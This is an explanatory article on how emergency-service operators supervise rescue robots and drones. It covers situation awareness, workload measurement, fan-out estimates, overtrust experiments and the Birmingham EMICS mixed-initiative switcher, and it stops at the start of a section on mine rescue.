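# Supervising autonomous systems in emergency response: shared control, shared awareness and operator workload

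## What supervising an autonomous system involves

Fire, police and rescue services use robots, drones and AI programs that do part of their work without a person controlling each move. Someone still gives the system its goal, watches what it does and steps in when it gets stuck. Engineers call this supervisory control. Much of its vocabulary comes from aviation and industrial plants, where the person in charge usually has a good view of the process and a reliable connection to it, while emergency crews often have neither.

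On 1 September 2016, just over a week after an earthquake wrecked the Italian town of Amatrice, a team from the European disaster-robot research project TRADR sent two ground robots into the half-collapsed church of San Francesco. The Italian fire service wanted 3D models of this church and a second one because both needed shoring up to prevent further collapse. Each robot had one operator, supported by a colleague. The operators never had a direct view of the robots while driving. In very tight spaces, they used one robot's camera to see the other's position.

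Now suppose that the radio link starts to fail. This is a common worry. *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Byung Hee Kim, a programme manager at the US Department of Homeland Security, mentioned tactical teams working deep inside buildings with unreliable radio coverage when explaining a field test of a robot dog and relay radios. At the church, the picture from one robot freezes, and its operator cannot tell whether the robot has stopped too. The other robot still has a signal but is running low on battery, and a fire officer wants to know whether a crew can go in. What the operator can do next depends on who is in command, how much the robots can do alone, and how much the people outside know about the inside of the church.

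### Where the operator sits

An operator, anyone who directs or assists the machine, works within a chain of command. The incident commander runs the response at the scene, setting objectives and directing the crews. A dispatcher, usually in a communications centre away from the scene, takes emergency calls, sends out units and tracks them. When an incident grows large, or several happen at once, the city or region also opens an emergency operations centre to coordinate the wider response.

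Under the American system, the emergency operations centre supports the incident commander, who directs the response. The centre's staff find resources, plan for what the scene will need later and pass on information, but they "do not normally perform command functions", according to *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2025), a course manual for responders. A routine incident at one site needs little or nothing from the centre. The manual also warns that emergency plans usually fail where support and command overlap, which is a reason to ask early who may give a robot a new task.

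Supervising autonomous systems in the field is a different job from supervising them from an operations centre. The field operator typically has one machine or a few, and makes decisions that last seconds or minutes. She can hear masonry shift, ask a firefighter what is behind a door, and perhaps have somebody drag the robot out. An operator in a centre may have machines at several sites and must choose among them. He has a better view of the whole city but a much worse view of any particular corridor, because everything he knows about it comes through a sensor, a network and a screen, any of which can delay the information without any visible sign.

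### Who may change the level of autonomy

Most of the field uses a definition of supervisory control from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. In his definition, people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop, meaning that it reads the sensors and corrects the motors without waiting for a person. Some systems run indefinitely while the operator checks on them occasionally and makes adjustments. Others carry out one instruction, report the result and wait for the next.

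This division of labour explains why a bad radio link affects some robots more than others. With a two-second delay, a robot steered by joystick may hit a wall before the operator's correction reaches it. A robot driving itself to a point on the map avoids the wall using its own sensors, so the delay only makes it wait longer for its next instruction.

The level of autonomy is how much of a task the robot does itself. The lowest level is teleoperation, in which a person steers. At a higher level, the operator steers and the robot brakes for obstacles. Above that, the operator clicks on a destination or asks for a search of the whole floor. The highest level is full autonomy. Each task has its own level, so the same robot can drive itself down a corridor but rely entirely on a person to judge whether a shape in the corner is a casualty.

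Systems also differ in who may change the level of autonomy during a task. Under human initiative, only the operator may change it. In one experiment described in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), operators guided a robot through a maze-like arena and could switch at any time between steering with a joypad and clicking on a destination. This arrangement outperformed both pure teleoperation and pure autonomy in various circumstances. The same researchers then built a robot that could also switch modes itself. Under this approach, called mixed initiative, the operator and the robot may each take or hand over control during the task, which creates a risk that they will repeatedly take it from each other.

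A useful test for mixed initiative is whether the level of autonomy can change while the person does nothing. A robot that calls for help usually fails this test, although people often describe it as mixed initiative. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, proposes a scheme in which several robots share one operator. A robot in difficulty pauses and its alert joins a queue while the others keep working. The robot determines when the alert goes out, but it cannot give itself more authority or put the operator in charge of the recovery before the operator chooses to respond. The robot in San Francesco has mixed initiative if it switches itself from teleoperation to driving back to the door when it loses its signal, but the operator keeps the initiative if the robot only halts and flashes a lamp.

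A robot that can only call for help may sit waiting in a burning building, while one with mixed initiative may do something sensible that its operator did not expect. The operator then has to work out what the robot is doing before she can safely intervene.

### What one person knows and what a team agrees on

Mica Endsley, who gave the first formal definition of situation awareness in 1988, divides it into three levels. The lowest is perceiving the relevant facts, such as that the robot is tilted, its tracks are spinning, its battery is at 30 per cent and the last video frame is twelve seconds old. The next is understanding what those facts mean. The tilt and the spinning tracks together mean that the robot is caught on a beam, and the age of the frame means that the operator can't tell from it whether anything is moving in the room now. The highest is projecting what will happen next, such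 as the battery running out before anyone can free the robot and drive it back.

A failing link makes it harder for the operator to perceive, interpret and predict events. Operators easily notice when pictures are missing. An old picture that still looks current is worse, because the operator keeps interpreting and predicting from it without realising that anything is missing. Automation can add to the problem by taking work away from the operator, who is left to monitor a machine that usually works correctly, a task people do badly. Both overload and prolonged boredom can reduce awareness.

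Shared awareness is agreement among the members of a team, human and machine, on the facts that their joint work depends on, whereas individual awareness concerns one person's own job. At Amatrice, the two robot operators needed to agree on where both robots were whenever one robot was filming the other, but they did not both need to know the temperature of each motor. Sending everyone all the information would make it harder to notice the few facts they need to agree on.

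Shared awareness can also be wrong. For example, the operator and the fire officer may both believe a robot's map that shows an open passage, when the passage collapsed ten minutes ago. Conversely, one team member's awareness can be accurate but not shared, as when the operator knows about the collapse but the robot's planner is still routing through the passage.

### Measuring awareness and workload

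Researchers must measure awareness indirectly. In the freeze-probe method, which Endsley developed as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, an experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the second robot is, why it stopped and what it will reach next. The experimenter then checks the answers against the state of the simulation. This gives a score for each of the three levels of awareness, which is more than most methods offer. But the method can't be used during a real fire, and the interruption may disturb the task. It also tests memory, although a competent operator may reasonably look up a number on the screen when she needs it rather than memorize it.

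Experimenters can ask probe questions while the task runs, but this gives the operator something else to do. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside a probe score, since an operator who is wrong is in more danger if they are also confident.

An older criticism of situation awareness is that accident investigators use the concept in a circular way. They infer from an operator's wrong action that she lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the action. Probe scores avoid this circularity to the extent that someone collects them before the outcome is known, which is a reason to accept their inconvenience.

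Workload is the demand of a task relative to the person's capacity. The standard way to measure it is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. These ratings depend on memory and don't show how workload varied during the session. An operator who was bored for twenty minutes and then overloaded for two can report a moderate workload, but a rescue service needs to know about the two minutes of overload.

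A secondary task measures the capacity an operator has left over from the main task. In *Plan or not* (2014), participants directed a remote robot in an urban search-and-rescue task and also answered puzzle questions, with a penalty of half a question's score for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Their puzzle accuracy and the time they spent on puzzles both differed significantly between robots with a planning capability and robots without one. But the puzzles are also work, and some people will neglect them to look after the robot while others will do the reverse, so a puzzle score means little unless the experimenter also monitors the main task.

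Sensors can record an operator's heart rate, blinking, skin response or brain activity throughout a mission without asking any questions. They detect changes that a questionnaire would miss, but heat, exertion and fear, all common in an emergency, can affect the same signals. Even in a calm setting, the different measures do not all change together. In *From One to Many* (2024), an experiment with robot swarms, people found the task harder as more robots became active, particularly in longer sessions, and their emotional arousal also rose. How pleasant or unpleasant they felt did not change measurably with the number of robots, so a researcher who asked only about that would have concluded that extra robots had no effect on the operator.

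### How many machines one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle before some must wait for attention. The usual formula goes back to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) sets it out using only two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot.

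Each robot goes through a cycle. It works alone for NT, then takes up the operator for IT, so the cycle lasts NT + IT and uses IT of the operator's time. The number of robots that one operator can fit into a cycle is therefore

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

With 300 seconds of neglect and 30 seconds of interaction, this gives (300 + 30) / 30 = 11 machines. While the first robot works alone, the operator serves ten others for 30 seconds each, then returns to the first as its 300 seconds end. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood used a simpler version, in which the optimal number is roughly autonomous time divided by interaction time, or ten in this example. The two versions differ more, proportionally, when robots can work alone only briefly. With 30 seconds each of neglect and interaction, the first gives two robots and the second gives one.

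Eleven robots is the upper limit, and at that number the operator is busy every second, with no time for a radio call or a mistake. The calculation also assumes that requests for help arrive evenly and independently of one another. If all eleven robots stop at once, the last waits 300 seconds for its 30 seconds of help. Emergencies tend to stop many machines at once, as happened to a robotaxi fleet during a San Francisco blackout.

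An operator with a low average workload can still face several alerts at once. *Reverse to Advance* estimates, from measurements on single robots, that ten robots sharing one operator would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of that person's time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Interaction time is easy to underestimate because it includes the time an operator needs to find out what is going on. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone-fleet supervision, includes an allowance for this. Taking manual control of a drone after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal took about 33 seconds, and the researchers added five seconds for understanding the situation. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, and each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average. Based on these times and the brief take-off checks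 that made up about half of all interactions, one operator could supervise at most roughly nine to twelve drones. Five seconds may be enough for a drone on an inspection job. But if the operator in the earlier example needs an extra 30 seconds to understand why each robot has stopped, interaction time doubles to 60 seconds and fan-out drops from eleven to six.

Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary widely across actual tasks. In Olsen and Wood's simulated search, adding robots beyond about eight gave diminishing returns, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve. The search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* yielded a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not, meaning that each robot took up around 43 or 60 per cent of a person's time, respectively. These two fan-outs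 are the most sobering of the estimates for rescue work, and the staffing at Amatrice was more cautious still, with four people for two robots.

None of these numbers is correct for every situation, because neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A pause that is harmless in a warehouse may be intolerable beside a casualty. For human subordinates, the American course manual recommends five per supervisor but adds that real incidents often need a very different ratio. Fan-out is a similarly rough guide. It is useful for showing what happens when interactions get longer, but it is a rather poor basis for deciding how many robots a fire chief should buy per operator.

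### Trust that matches the machine

An operator who cannot check everything a system does has to trust some of it. Trust calibration is the match between how far she relies on the system and how reliable it is in that situation. Over-reliance means following the system where it is likely to be wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring or redoing work that it does well. Reliability usually varies with conditions. Suppose a robot's casualty detector is right nine times in ten in clear air and six times in ten in smoke. An operator who gives its alerts the same weight in both conditions is miscalibrated in at least one of them, even if her overall opinion of the robot is accurate.

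The best-known demonstration of over-reliance in an emergency is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

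All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it perform badly. The researchers then tested robots that performed even worse. For several people, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In other runs, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Some participants still followed its instructions. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

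In other experiments, people followed robots far less uniformly. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of a virtual maze, and their self-reported trust fell by 53 per cent when the robot guided them poorly. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) placed 480 online participants in a simulated office. With no crowd, 75 per cent followed a robot that led the way and had made no mistakes, and 60 per cent followed one that had made mistakes. When a crowd ran in the opposite direction, the figures were 45 and 12 per cent.

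One explanation is that real smoke frightens people but a countdown on a screen does not. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that felt danger may make people readier to shift responsibility to the robot. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and the volunteers in the smoky corridor knew they were taking part in a university study, though not which one. Wagner (2021) concedes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that his laboratory's physical experiments have confirmed its simulations only with "mixed results". Virtual reality may narrow the gap. A UC Merced profile of the psychologist Colin Holbrook describes simulated fires with heat and the smell of burning, and one study in which over half the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

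A larger difficulty in applying these findings to rescue crews is that the people in the corridor and the maze were evacuees, who could only choose whether to follow the robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner themselves consider the difference between an evacuee's trust and an operator's to be significant. Operators have training, a record of how the machine has behaved and usually some means of stopping it. They also have other machines to look after, which may leave them less time to question what each one is doing.

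The participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) were somewhat closer to her position. They had to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation and then heard a robot's opinion, which disagreed with theirs at random. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final ones about 50 per cent, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. Yet in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a computer could judge right and wrong at all, and one called it useful for intelligence but not for advice. People's trust in robots evidently varies. For an operator at a collapsed church, the evacuation experiment is a good reason to test for over-reliance, but it is no basis for predicting how often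 it will happen.

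## Passing control of one robot between operator and software

A busy operator may not notice for some time that a robot has stopped. A robot allowed to change its own level of autonomy could carry on without her, but it could also take over from someone who was driving well. Manolis Chiou, Rustam Stolkin and colleagues at the University of Birmingham have studied this problem since the mid-2010s, mostly by having volunteers drive one robot through a mock disaster site. Their robot has only two levels of autonomy: teleoperation by joypad, and autonomous navigation to a point that the operator clicks on the map.

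In the group's early experiments, only the operator could switch, and people did not switch purely to improve performance. Many kept returning to one level of autonomy, perhaps because they distrusted the software or liked to be in control. An operator too preoccupied to press the button also got no help. Chiou, Stolkin and Nick Hawes therefore wrote the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS), a program that could switch for the operator. They describe it in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*.

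### What makes EMICS switch

EMICS compares the robot's progress with an ideal calculated by an "expert", a second navigation planner that runs alongside the one driving the robot. The expert has the floor plan, the robot's position and its destination, but no information about obstacles missing from the plan. It continually calculates how fast the robot would be moving towards its destination if nothing unexpected were in the way, which is a deliberately optimistic standard.

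The shortfall at any moment is the expert's speed minus the robot's actual speed:

e(t) = expert speed − actual speed

Robots slow down briefly for all sorts of harmless reasons, so EMICS does not act on a single reading. It keeps a running average in which the newest reading counts for 6 per cent and the previous average for 94 per cent:

E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t−1)

The researchers found the 6 per cent figure by replaying recorded runs from an earlier experiment in which only the operators, who were volunteers, could switch. They tried many combinations of weighting and trigger level to find the one that best matched when the operators had switched, with a penalty for switches that no operator had made. The best trigger level was an average shortfall of 0.07 metres per second. EMICS's threshold for a serious delay is therefore based on when those volunteers switched.

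A pilot version that switched whenever the average crossed 0.07 switched far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which sorts numbers into overlapping categories instead of dividing them at a single line. An average shortfall can be partly "medium" and partly "large", and on the published curves "large" starts to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074. The program also classes the robot's speed as forward, zero or reverse. It then applies three rules:

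- If the shortfall is small or medium, leave the level of autonomy alone.
- If the shortfall is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the shortfall is large and the robot is reversing, leave the level alone, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of a tight spot.

After each switch, EMICS restarts the average and makes no further switch for a couple of seconds.

Suppose the operator is steering but stops to mark a casualty on a paper map, and the robot stands still. At every reading the shortfall is 0.10 metres per second, the highest value on EMICS's scale. The average starts from zero. After one reading it is 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006. After two it is 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.006, or about 0.012. It reaches 0.046 after ten readings and 0.074 after 22, when EMICS switches to autonomous navigation. At an invented rate of five readings a second, that takes a little over four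 seconds. If the operator starts driving at the expert's speed after the tenth reading, the average falls and EMICS does not switch. A robot that is always 0.05 metres per second too slow never triggers a switch, since its average cannot rise above 0.05.

When EMICS switches control, it passes the robot from the operator to the software or back, depending on who is driving. It does not estimate which of them would do better. Its design assumes that the one taking over can fix the problem, and that the operator is willing to give up or accept control whenever the program switches.

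### Mixed initiative against human initiative

The first test used a simulated robot in an arena of 11 by 13.5 metres. Sixteen people, mostly male students in their early twenties, drove it from one end to the other and back. In one part of the arena, the experimenters added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which worsened autonomous navigation. In another, they handed the operator ten cards, each showing two 3D objects, and asked whether the objects were identical or mirror images. They told participants to prioritise the cards over driving. Both disruptions happened on the way out and again on the way back. Everyone completed one run under mixed initiative and one in which only EMICS could switch control.

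The second test used a real robot in a university building, on weekends and out of hours. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After leaving each area, the operator had to sketch the findings and the robot's path on a floor plan. Simulated faults were unnecessary this time because shiny surfaces disturbed the laser and weak WiFi in one office delayed both the commands and the video. The researchers added one obstacle, a box that narrowed a doorway and was missing from the robot's map.

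| Test and arrangement | Mean time (seconds) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, only the operator may switch | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulator, either may switch | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Simulator, only EMICS may switch | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Real robot, teleoperation only | 366.3 | 38.9 | none |
| Real robot, only the operator may switch | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
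| Real robot, either may switch | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

In the simulator, mixed initiative was significantly faster than human initiative, and people found it significantly less demanding. They finished a set of cards in 34.5 seconds with mixed initiative, about as quickly as when they had no robot to drive, compared with 40 seconds with human initiative. Collisions and mistakes on the cards did not differ significantly.

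The human-initiative figures came from the same 16 people's runs in an experiment seven months earlier, so the participants had already driven this arena and matched these shapes when they tried EMICS. Under mixed initiative, EMICS made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four people it made none. So few switches are unlikely to have saved 44 seconds by themselves. Reassurance may have helped too, as one participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "at least" do something meaningful. But practice is an obvious alternative explanation, as the researchers acknowledge.

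In the real-robot test, everyone tried all three arrangements in varied order, which removed this problem, and the advantage disappeared. Human initiative was significantly faster and significantly less demanding than teleoperation. Mixed initiative fell between the two. Its time did not differ significantly from either, and its workload was only marginally lower than that of teleoperation (p = 0.05). Speed and errors on the sketching task did not differ significantly. Twelve people are too few to prove that mixed and human initiative are equally good, but the result gives no reason to add EMICS to a robot whose operator can already switch for herself.

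### The conflict for control

Some of the trouble came from operators doing sensible things that the program could not recognise. For example, an operator sends the robot to the middle of an office, sees a hazard sign there and takes the joypad to drive closer and read it. The expert planner's destination is still the middle of the office. The robot is no longer making progress towards it, so the shortfall builds up and EMICS switches to autonomous navigation. The operator, who has not finished looking, switches back. Operators struggling to squeeze the robot past the box in the doorway had the same experience. Chiou and his co-authors call this the conflict for control.

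The enforced pause after each switch did not prevent it, because inspecting a sign or working through a gap takes longer than a couple of seconds. The rule about reversing covers only one kind of manoeuvre.

The number of switches fits this account. With EMICS running, the operator and software together switched about 15 times per run, compared with nine under human initiative. EMICS made 3.4 of those switches and the operator made the other 11.7, which is 2.6 more than when she had sole control. Operators would produce roughly this increase by undoing most of the program's switches, although averages cannot confirm that they did. Runs with more EMICS switches also took longer (r = 0.68). The researchers suggest that the conflict may have slowed people down, or that people who were already struggling may have triggered more switches.

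Many participants said they generally trusted EMICS but sometimes found it intrusive and felt unable to drive freely. Others considered it redundant because pressing the button was easy enough. These complaints matter for emergency work because destinations change often. For example, a firefighter who hears knocking behind a wall will want to leave the planned route at once.

### Redesigning the switcher

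One fix is to check whether the operator is available before giving her control of the robot. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, added an ordinary webcam and a neural network that estimates which way the operator's head is turned. The program smooths this estimate over time and compares it with recordings of people who were or were not paying attention to the control screen. If the operator is looking away, the robot stays in autonomous navigation or switches to it, however large the shortfall. Otherwise, rules much like the original ones apply.

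The new rule matters most when the robot and the operator both have difficulties at the same time. Suppose laser noise slows autonomous navigation while the operator is busy with the shape-matching task. The original EMICS detects a large shortfall and gives her control of the robot while she is busy. Petousakis and colleagues made the two disruptions overlap in a simulated search for cardboard boxes, and some operators were frustrated when they were given control this way. When the system used the webcam, the robot kept driving itself in this situation.

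Eight people tried both versions. Their average times were almost identical, at 242 seconds with the original and 243.5 with the webcam. The webcam version had slightly better averages for workload (30.4 against 34.9), correct answers (8.5 against 7.6) and number of switches (5.5 against 6.4). None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice, but not that it helps. The results also leave out collisions, which a robot driving on bad laser readings might cause. Head direction is a crude guide to attention, since an operator can face the screen while listening to the incident commander, and a respirator might interfere with the webcam's tracking.

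Knowing only that the operator was available would not have helped the one reading the hazard sign, since she was looking straight at the screen. The program also needs some idea of where she is trying to go. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) presents HierEMICS, a larger redesign that uses information about the operator's state and intent. Its decisions to switch control depend on how critical the situation is.

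The software can estimate the operator's intent by giving each destination on a list a probability. In an invented example, it might start by treating the office centre and the hazard sign as equally likely. If the operator turns towards the sign and keeps approaching it, the sign becomes more probable and the centre less so, and her poor progress towards the centre stops counting as a failure. The method depends on the list including the right destinations, and the source of the knocking behind the wall will not be on it until somebody adds it.

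In a simulated comparison with the original EMICS, HierEMICS produced significantly fewer conflicts for control and fewer collisions, and it switched control more efficiently. This is the best evidence so far that giving the software more information about the operator reduces these conflicts. To justify its added complexity, however, HierEMICS would also have to outperform an arrangement in which only the operator can switch control, which has no conflicts of this kind.

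Another approach is to have the software request control from the operator. In the original paper, Chiou and colleagues suggested that an operator might refuse to hand over control mid-manoeuvre, while the software might insist in a critical situation. The group developed this idea in *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2022).

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) let the software take control from the human only if both agree. The human may override the software without its agreement, but the model allows for people who fail to step in when they should by giving an override a probability p of happening.

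The rule for when an override is worthwhile follows from a comparison of costs. Let D be the future cost that the team would avoid by having the human drive, and H the cost to her of taking over, such as the break in her attention. The expected saving is p × D, so she should step in when p × D is at least H, or equivalently when

D ≥ H / p

Suppose H is 2. The saving must then be at least 2.5 for an alert operator with p = 0.8 and at least 5 for a tired one with p = 0.4, so the robot has to perform much worse before an override by the tired operator is worthwhile. In a simulated test of holding a quadrotor drone at a set altitude, this method had a lower cost than leaving either the human or the software in charge throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan leave matching p to real operators for future work.

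Requiring consent would have protected the operator reading the hazard sign, but it would also disable mixed initiative when it is most justified. If the radio link fails while the operator is steering, or she collapses, she can't consent, so the software can't take over. A practical system would probably need an exception for silence, and its designers would have to decide how long the silence must last before the robot may act.

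### Trust, personality and practice

A later Birmingham experiment examined the effect of practice with these arrangements. Twenty students and staff, aged 22 to 41, drove a simulated robot to a victim and back five times, ten with human initiative and ten with mixed initiative. At random, non-overlapping times in each run, the laser became noisy for 30 seconds and a shape-matching task occupied the operator for another 30.

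For *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), Chiou, McCabe and colleagues asked participants to rate six statements from 1 to 5 after each run. Under mixed initiative, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 in the first run to 4.9 in the fifth, participants' confidence in their own ability and contribution from 3.75 to 4.5, and their sense that they and the robot understood each other's intentions from 4.15 to 4.8. All three increases were statistically significant. The same ratings also rose under human initiative, but not significantly.

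The data do not support the conclusion that mixed initiative builds trust faster. Averaged over the five runs, none of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups, and a significant rise in one group alongside a non-significant rise in the other does not show that the groups differ. Rising trust also does not mean that trust was better calibrated. The robot was about equally reliable in every run, so nobody had a reason to trust it less, and the questionnaire did not separate trust in its driving from trust in its decisions to switch control.

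The same study measured locus of control, a personality trait. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions, while people with an external locus attribute it more to luck or powerful others. Participants with a more internal locus trusted the robot less under human initiative (a significant correlation of −0.67), but the study found no such relationship under mixed initiative. The study suggests that people who feel solely responsible find it hard to hand over a task voluntarily, and so never learn how well the robot would do it.

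That idea is interesting, but it rests on data from ten people. All 20 participants had average or strongly internal scores, so the study provides no evidence about people with a markedly external locus of control. The trait also showed no significant relationship with driving time, number of switches or use of autonomous navigation in either group. This evidence does not justify using personality tests to choose robot operators for a rescue service.

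Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, used the same experimental design to measure the effect of practice. All the volunteers first had 20 to 25 minutes of training and passed a driving test, but their average times still fell significantly between the first and fifth runs, from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds under human initiative and from 291.5 to 281.6 under mixed initiative. One of the experimenters, an experienced driver, took 273 seconds under human initiative and 272 under mixed initiative. The volunteers had therefore not reached their limit after about an hour and a quarter.

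The two arrangements produced similar times once nobody had a seven-month head start. The 1.5-second difference in the fifth run was not significant. But volunteers took about 281 seconds and an expert took 272, so there was little room for either arrangement to do better, and Chiou and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might favour mixed initiative. They also attribute part of EMICS's earlier advantage to learning. Learning may not explain all of it, because practice cut times by less than 4 per cent over five runs, while the difference in the first EMICS test was more than 10 per cent.

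The other effects of practice are weaker. People under mixed initiative switched less often by the fifth run (3.7 times, down from 6), but this was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. Their shape-matching scores were significantly above those from a session without the robot, though not above those from their first run. Reported workload was higher under mixed initiative (37.5 against 31), the opposite of the first EMICS test, but the difference was not significant.

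### From student volunteers to rescue crews

Trained responders differ from these volunteers, but they are not always better at driving robots. At Fukushima in 2011, power-plant workers operated robots after only brief training, often for many hours in hazmat suits and with dosimeter alarms going off. At the World Trade Center in 2001, operators were short of sleep and could see little through the dust. The student volunteers were probably about as inexperienced as the Fukushima workers, but they were not under comparable strain, and they knew in advance that they would face a distraction and a sensor fault.

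Experience appears to affect when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once in each by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself. After novices' interventions, the robot did not cover significantly more ground than it would have covered alone. Novices were still as confident as experienced users, and intermediate users were the least confident.

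This matters for EMICS because its measure of a serious delay is based on volunteers' switches. If experienced operators are more patient, a program trained on novices will interrupt them too soon. However, the experienced group had only five people, and their experience was with the simulator or with robotics, not with fires or collapsed buildings. In the learning study, EMICS made no switches for the experienced driver, which suggests that it might not interrupt such a person on an easy route.

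The map is likely to be a bigger obstacle. EMICS needs a floor plan, a known destination and a planner that can calculate a realistic speed for the route. In a collapsed building, the plan may show a doorway that is now blocked by rubble. The planner would still calculate a brisk speed through it, though any driver, human or software, would have to crawl. EMICS could then keep switching between operator and software even though neither could go faster. The Birmingham group's *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022) measures the robot's condition more directly, by combining several indicators into a single score. The score fell as the robot's performance deteriorated, and lower scores were associated with longer completion times. A low score could help distinguish a robot in difficulty from an operator who has changed her mind.

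Two levels of autonomy are also fewer than many newer rescue robots have. *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, has three. So does *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for robot teams in which the operator can drive a robot, give it a single task or leave it to carry out the mission. A switcher with two levels only has to determine that something is wrong, while one with three also has to determine which of the other two levels would be better. The EMICS paper proposes that a medium shortfall would bring in shared steering instead of full autonomy, but the experiments did not test this rule.

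Researchers have moved beyond the original switcher, but its limits remain. The Birmingham group and partners in Karlsruhe have tested switchers based on forecasts, as Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) looks beyond the group's earlier disaster studies to robots that carry an arm on a moving base. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) cites a 2025 preprint, co-written by Stolkin, on predicting what the operator of such a robot intends to do. An arm makes intent harder to infer, since an operator who drives up to a valve may want to read it, turn it or move it out of the way.

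*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes measuring and managing trust during a mission, which would suit the changing conditions of a rescue better than a questionnaire afterwards. Studies still commonly use student volunteers. For example, *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026), a study from Delft, recruited 20 of them and ran entirely online.

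The finding most likely to carry over to a fire service is that letting the operator switch levels of autonomy works better than making her steer all the time. This held on a real robot, with real WiFi delays and unplanned sensor noise. The case for letting the software switch levels as well rests largely on emergencies in which the operator cannot, such as a lost connection or a sudden injury. Chiou et al. give this as a reason for building EMICS, but neither of their two experiments with it included a lost connection or an unavailable operator.

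## What rescue crews need to know from a robot with incomplete data

When a robot stops transmitting, the people outside have only its last message and what they can infer from it. They should expect this in an underground mine. After an explosion, fire, roof fall or flood, American rescue teams set up a base in fresh air and walk into the damaged workings with breathing apparatus, gas detectors and lifelines. The command centre plans from the teams' intermittent spoken reports and partial maps. A robot sent ahead could spare the teams some of the danger, but its reports will also have gaps.

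### How a mine degrades data

Satellite positioning doesn't work underground, so a robot has to estimate its position from its own sensors. Dust and smoke interfere with the cameras and laser scanners it uses for this, and in a narrow passage it may have no room to turn for a better view. Rock blocks radio signals, and a cable used in place of radio can snag on debris. *Enhancing Emergency Response* (2025), a review of mine-rescue interfaces, also describes the "soda-straw" effect, in which a narrow camera view makes operators concentrate on the next few metres and lose track of where the robot is.

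These problems have stopped robots in real disasters. According to *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026), an interview study from the University of Kentucky and partners, a robot called Wolverine tangled its cable and lost power at the Sago Mine in 2006. Its single operator also could not drive it and track its location at the same time. At Crandall Canyon in 2007, dust interfered with another robot's sensors and the ground was unstable. At Beaconsfield in Australia, the tunnels were too tight for rescuers to use their robot.

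### What mine rescuers asked for

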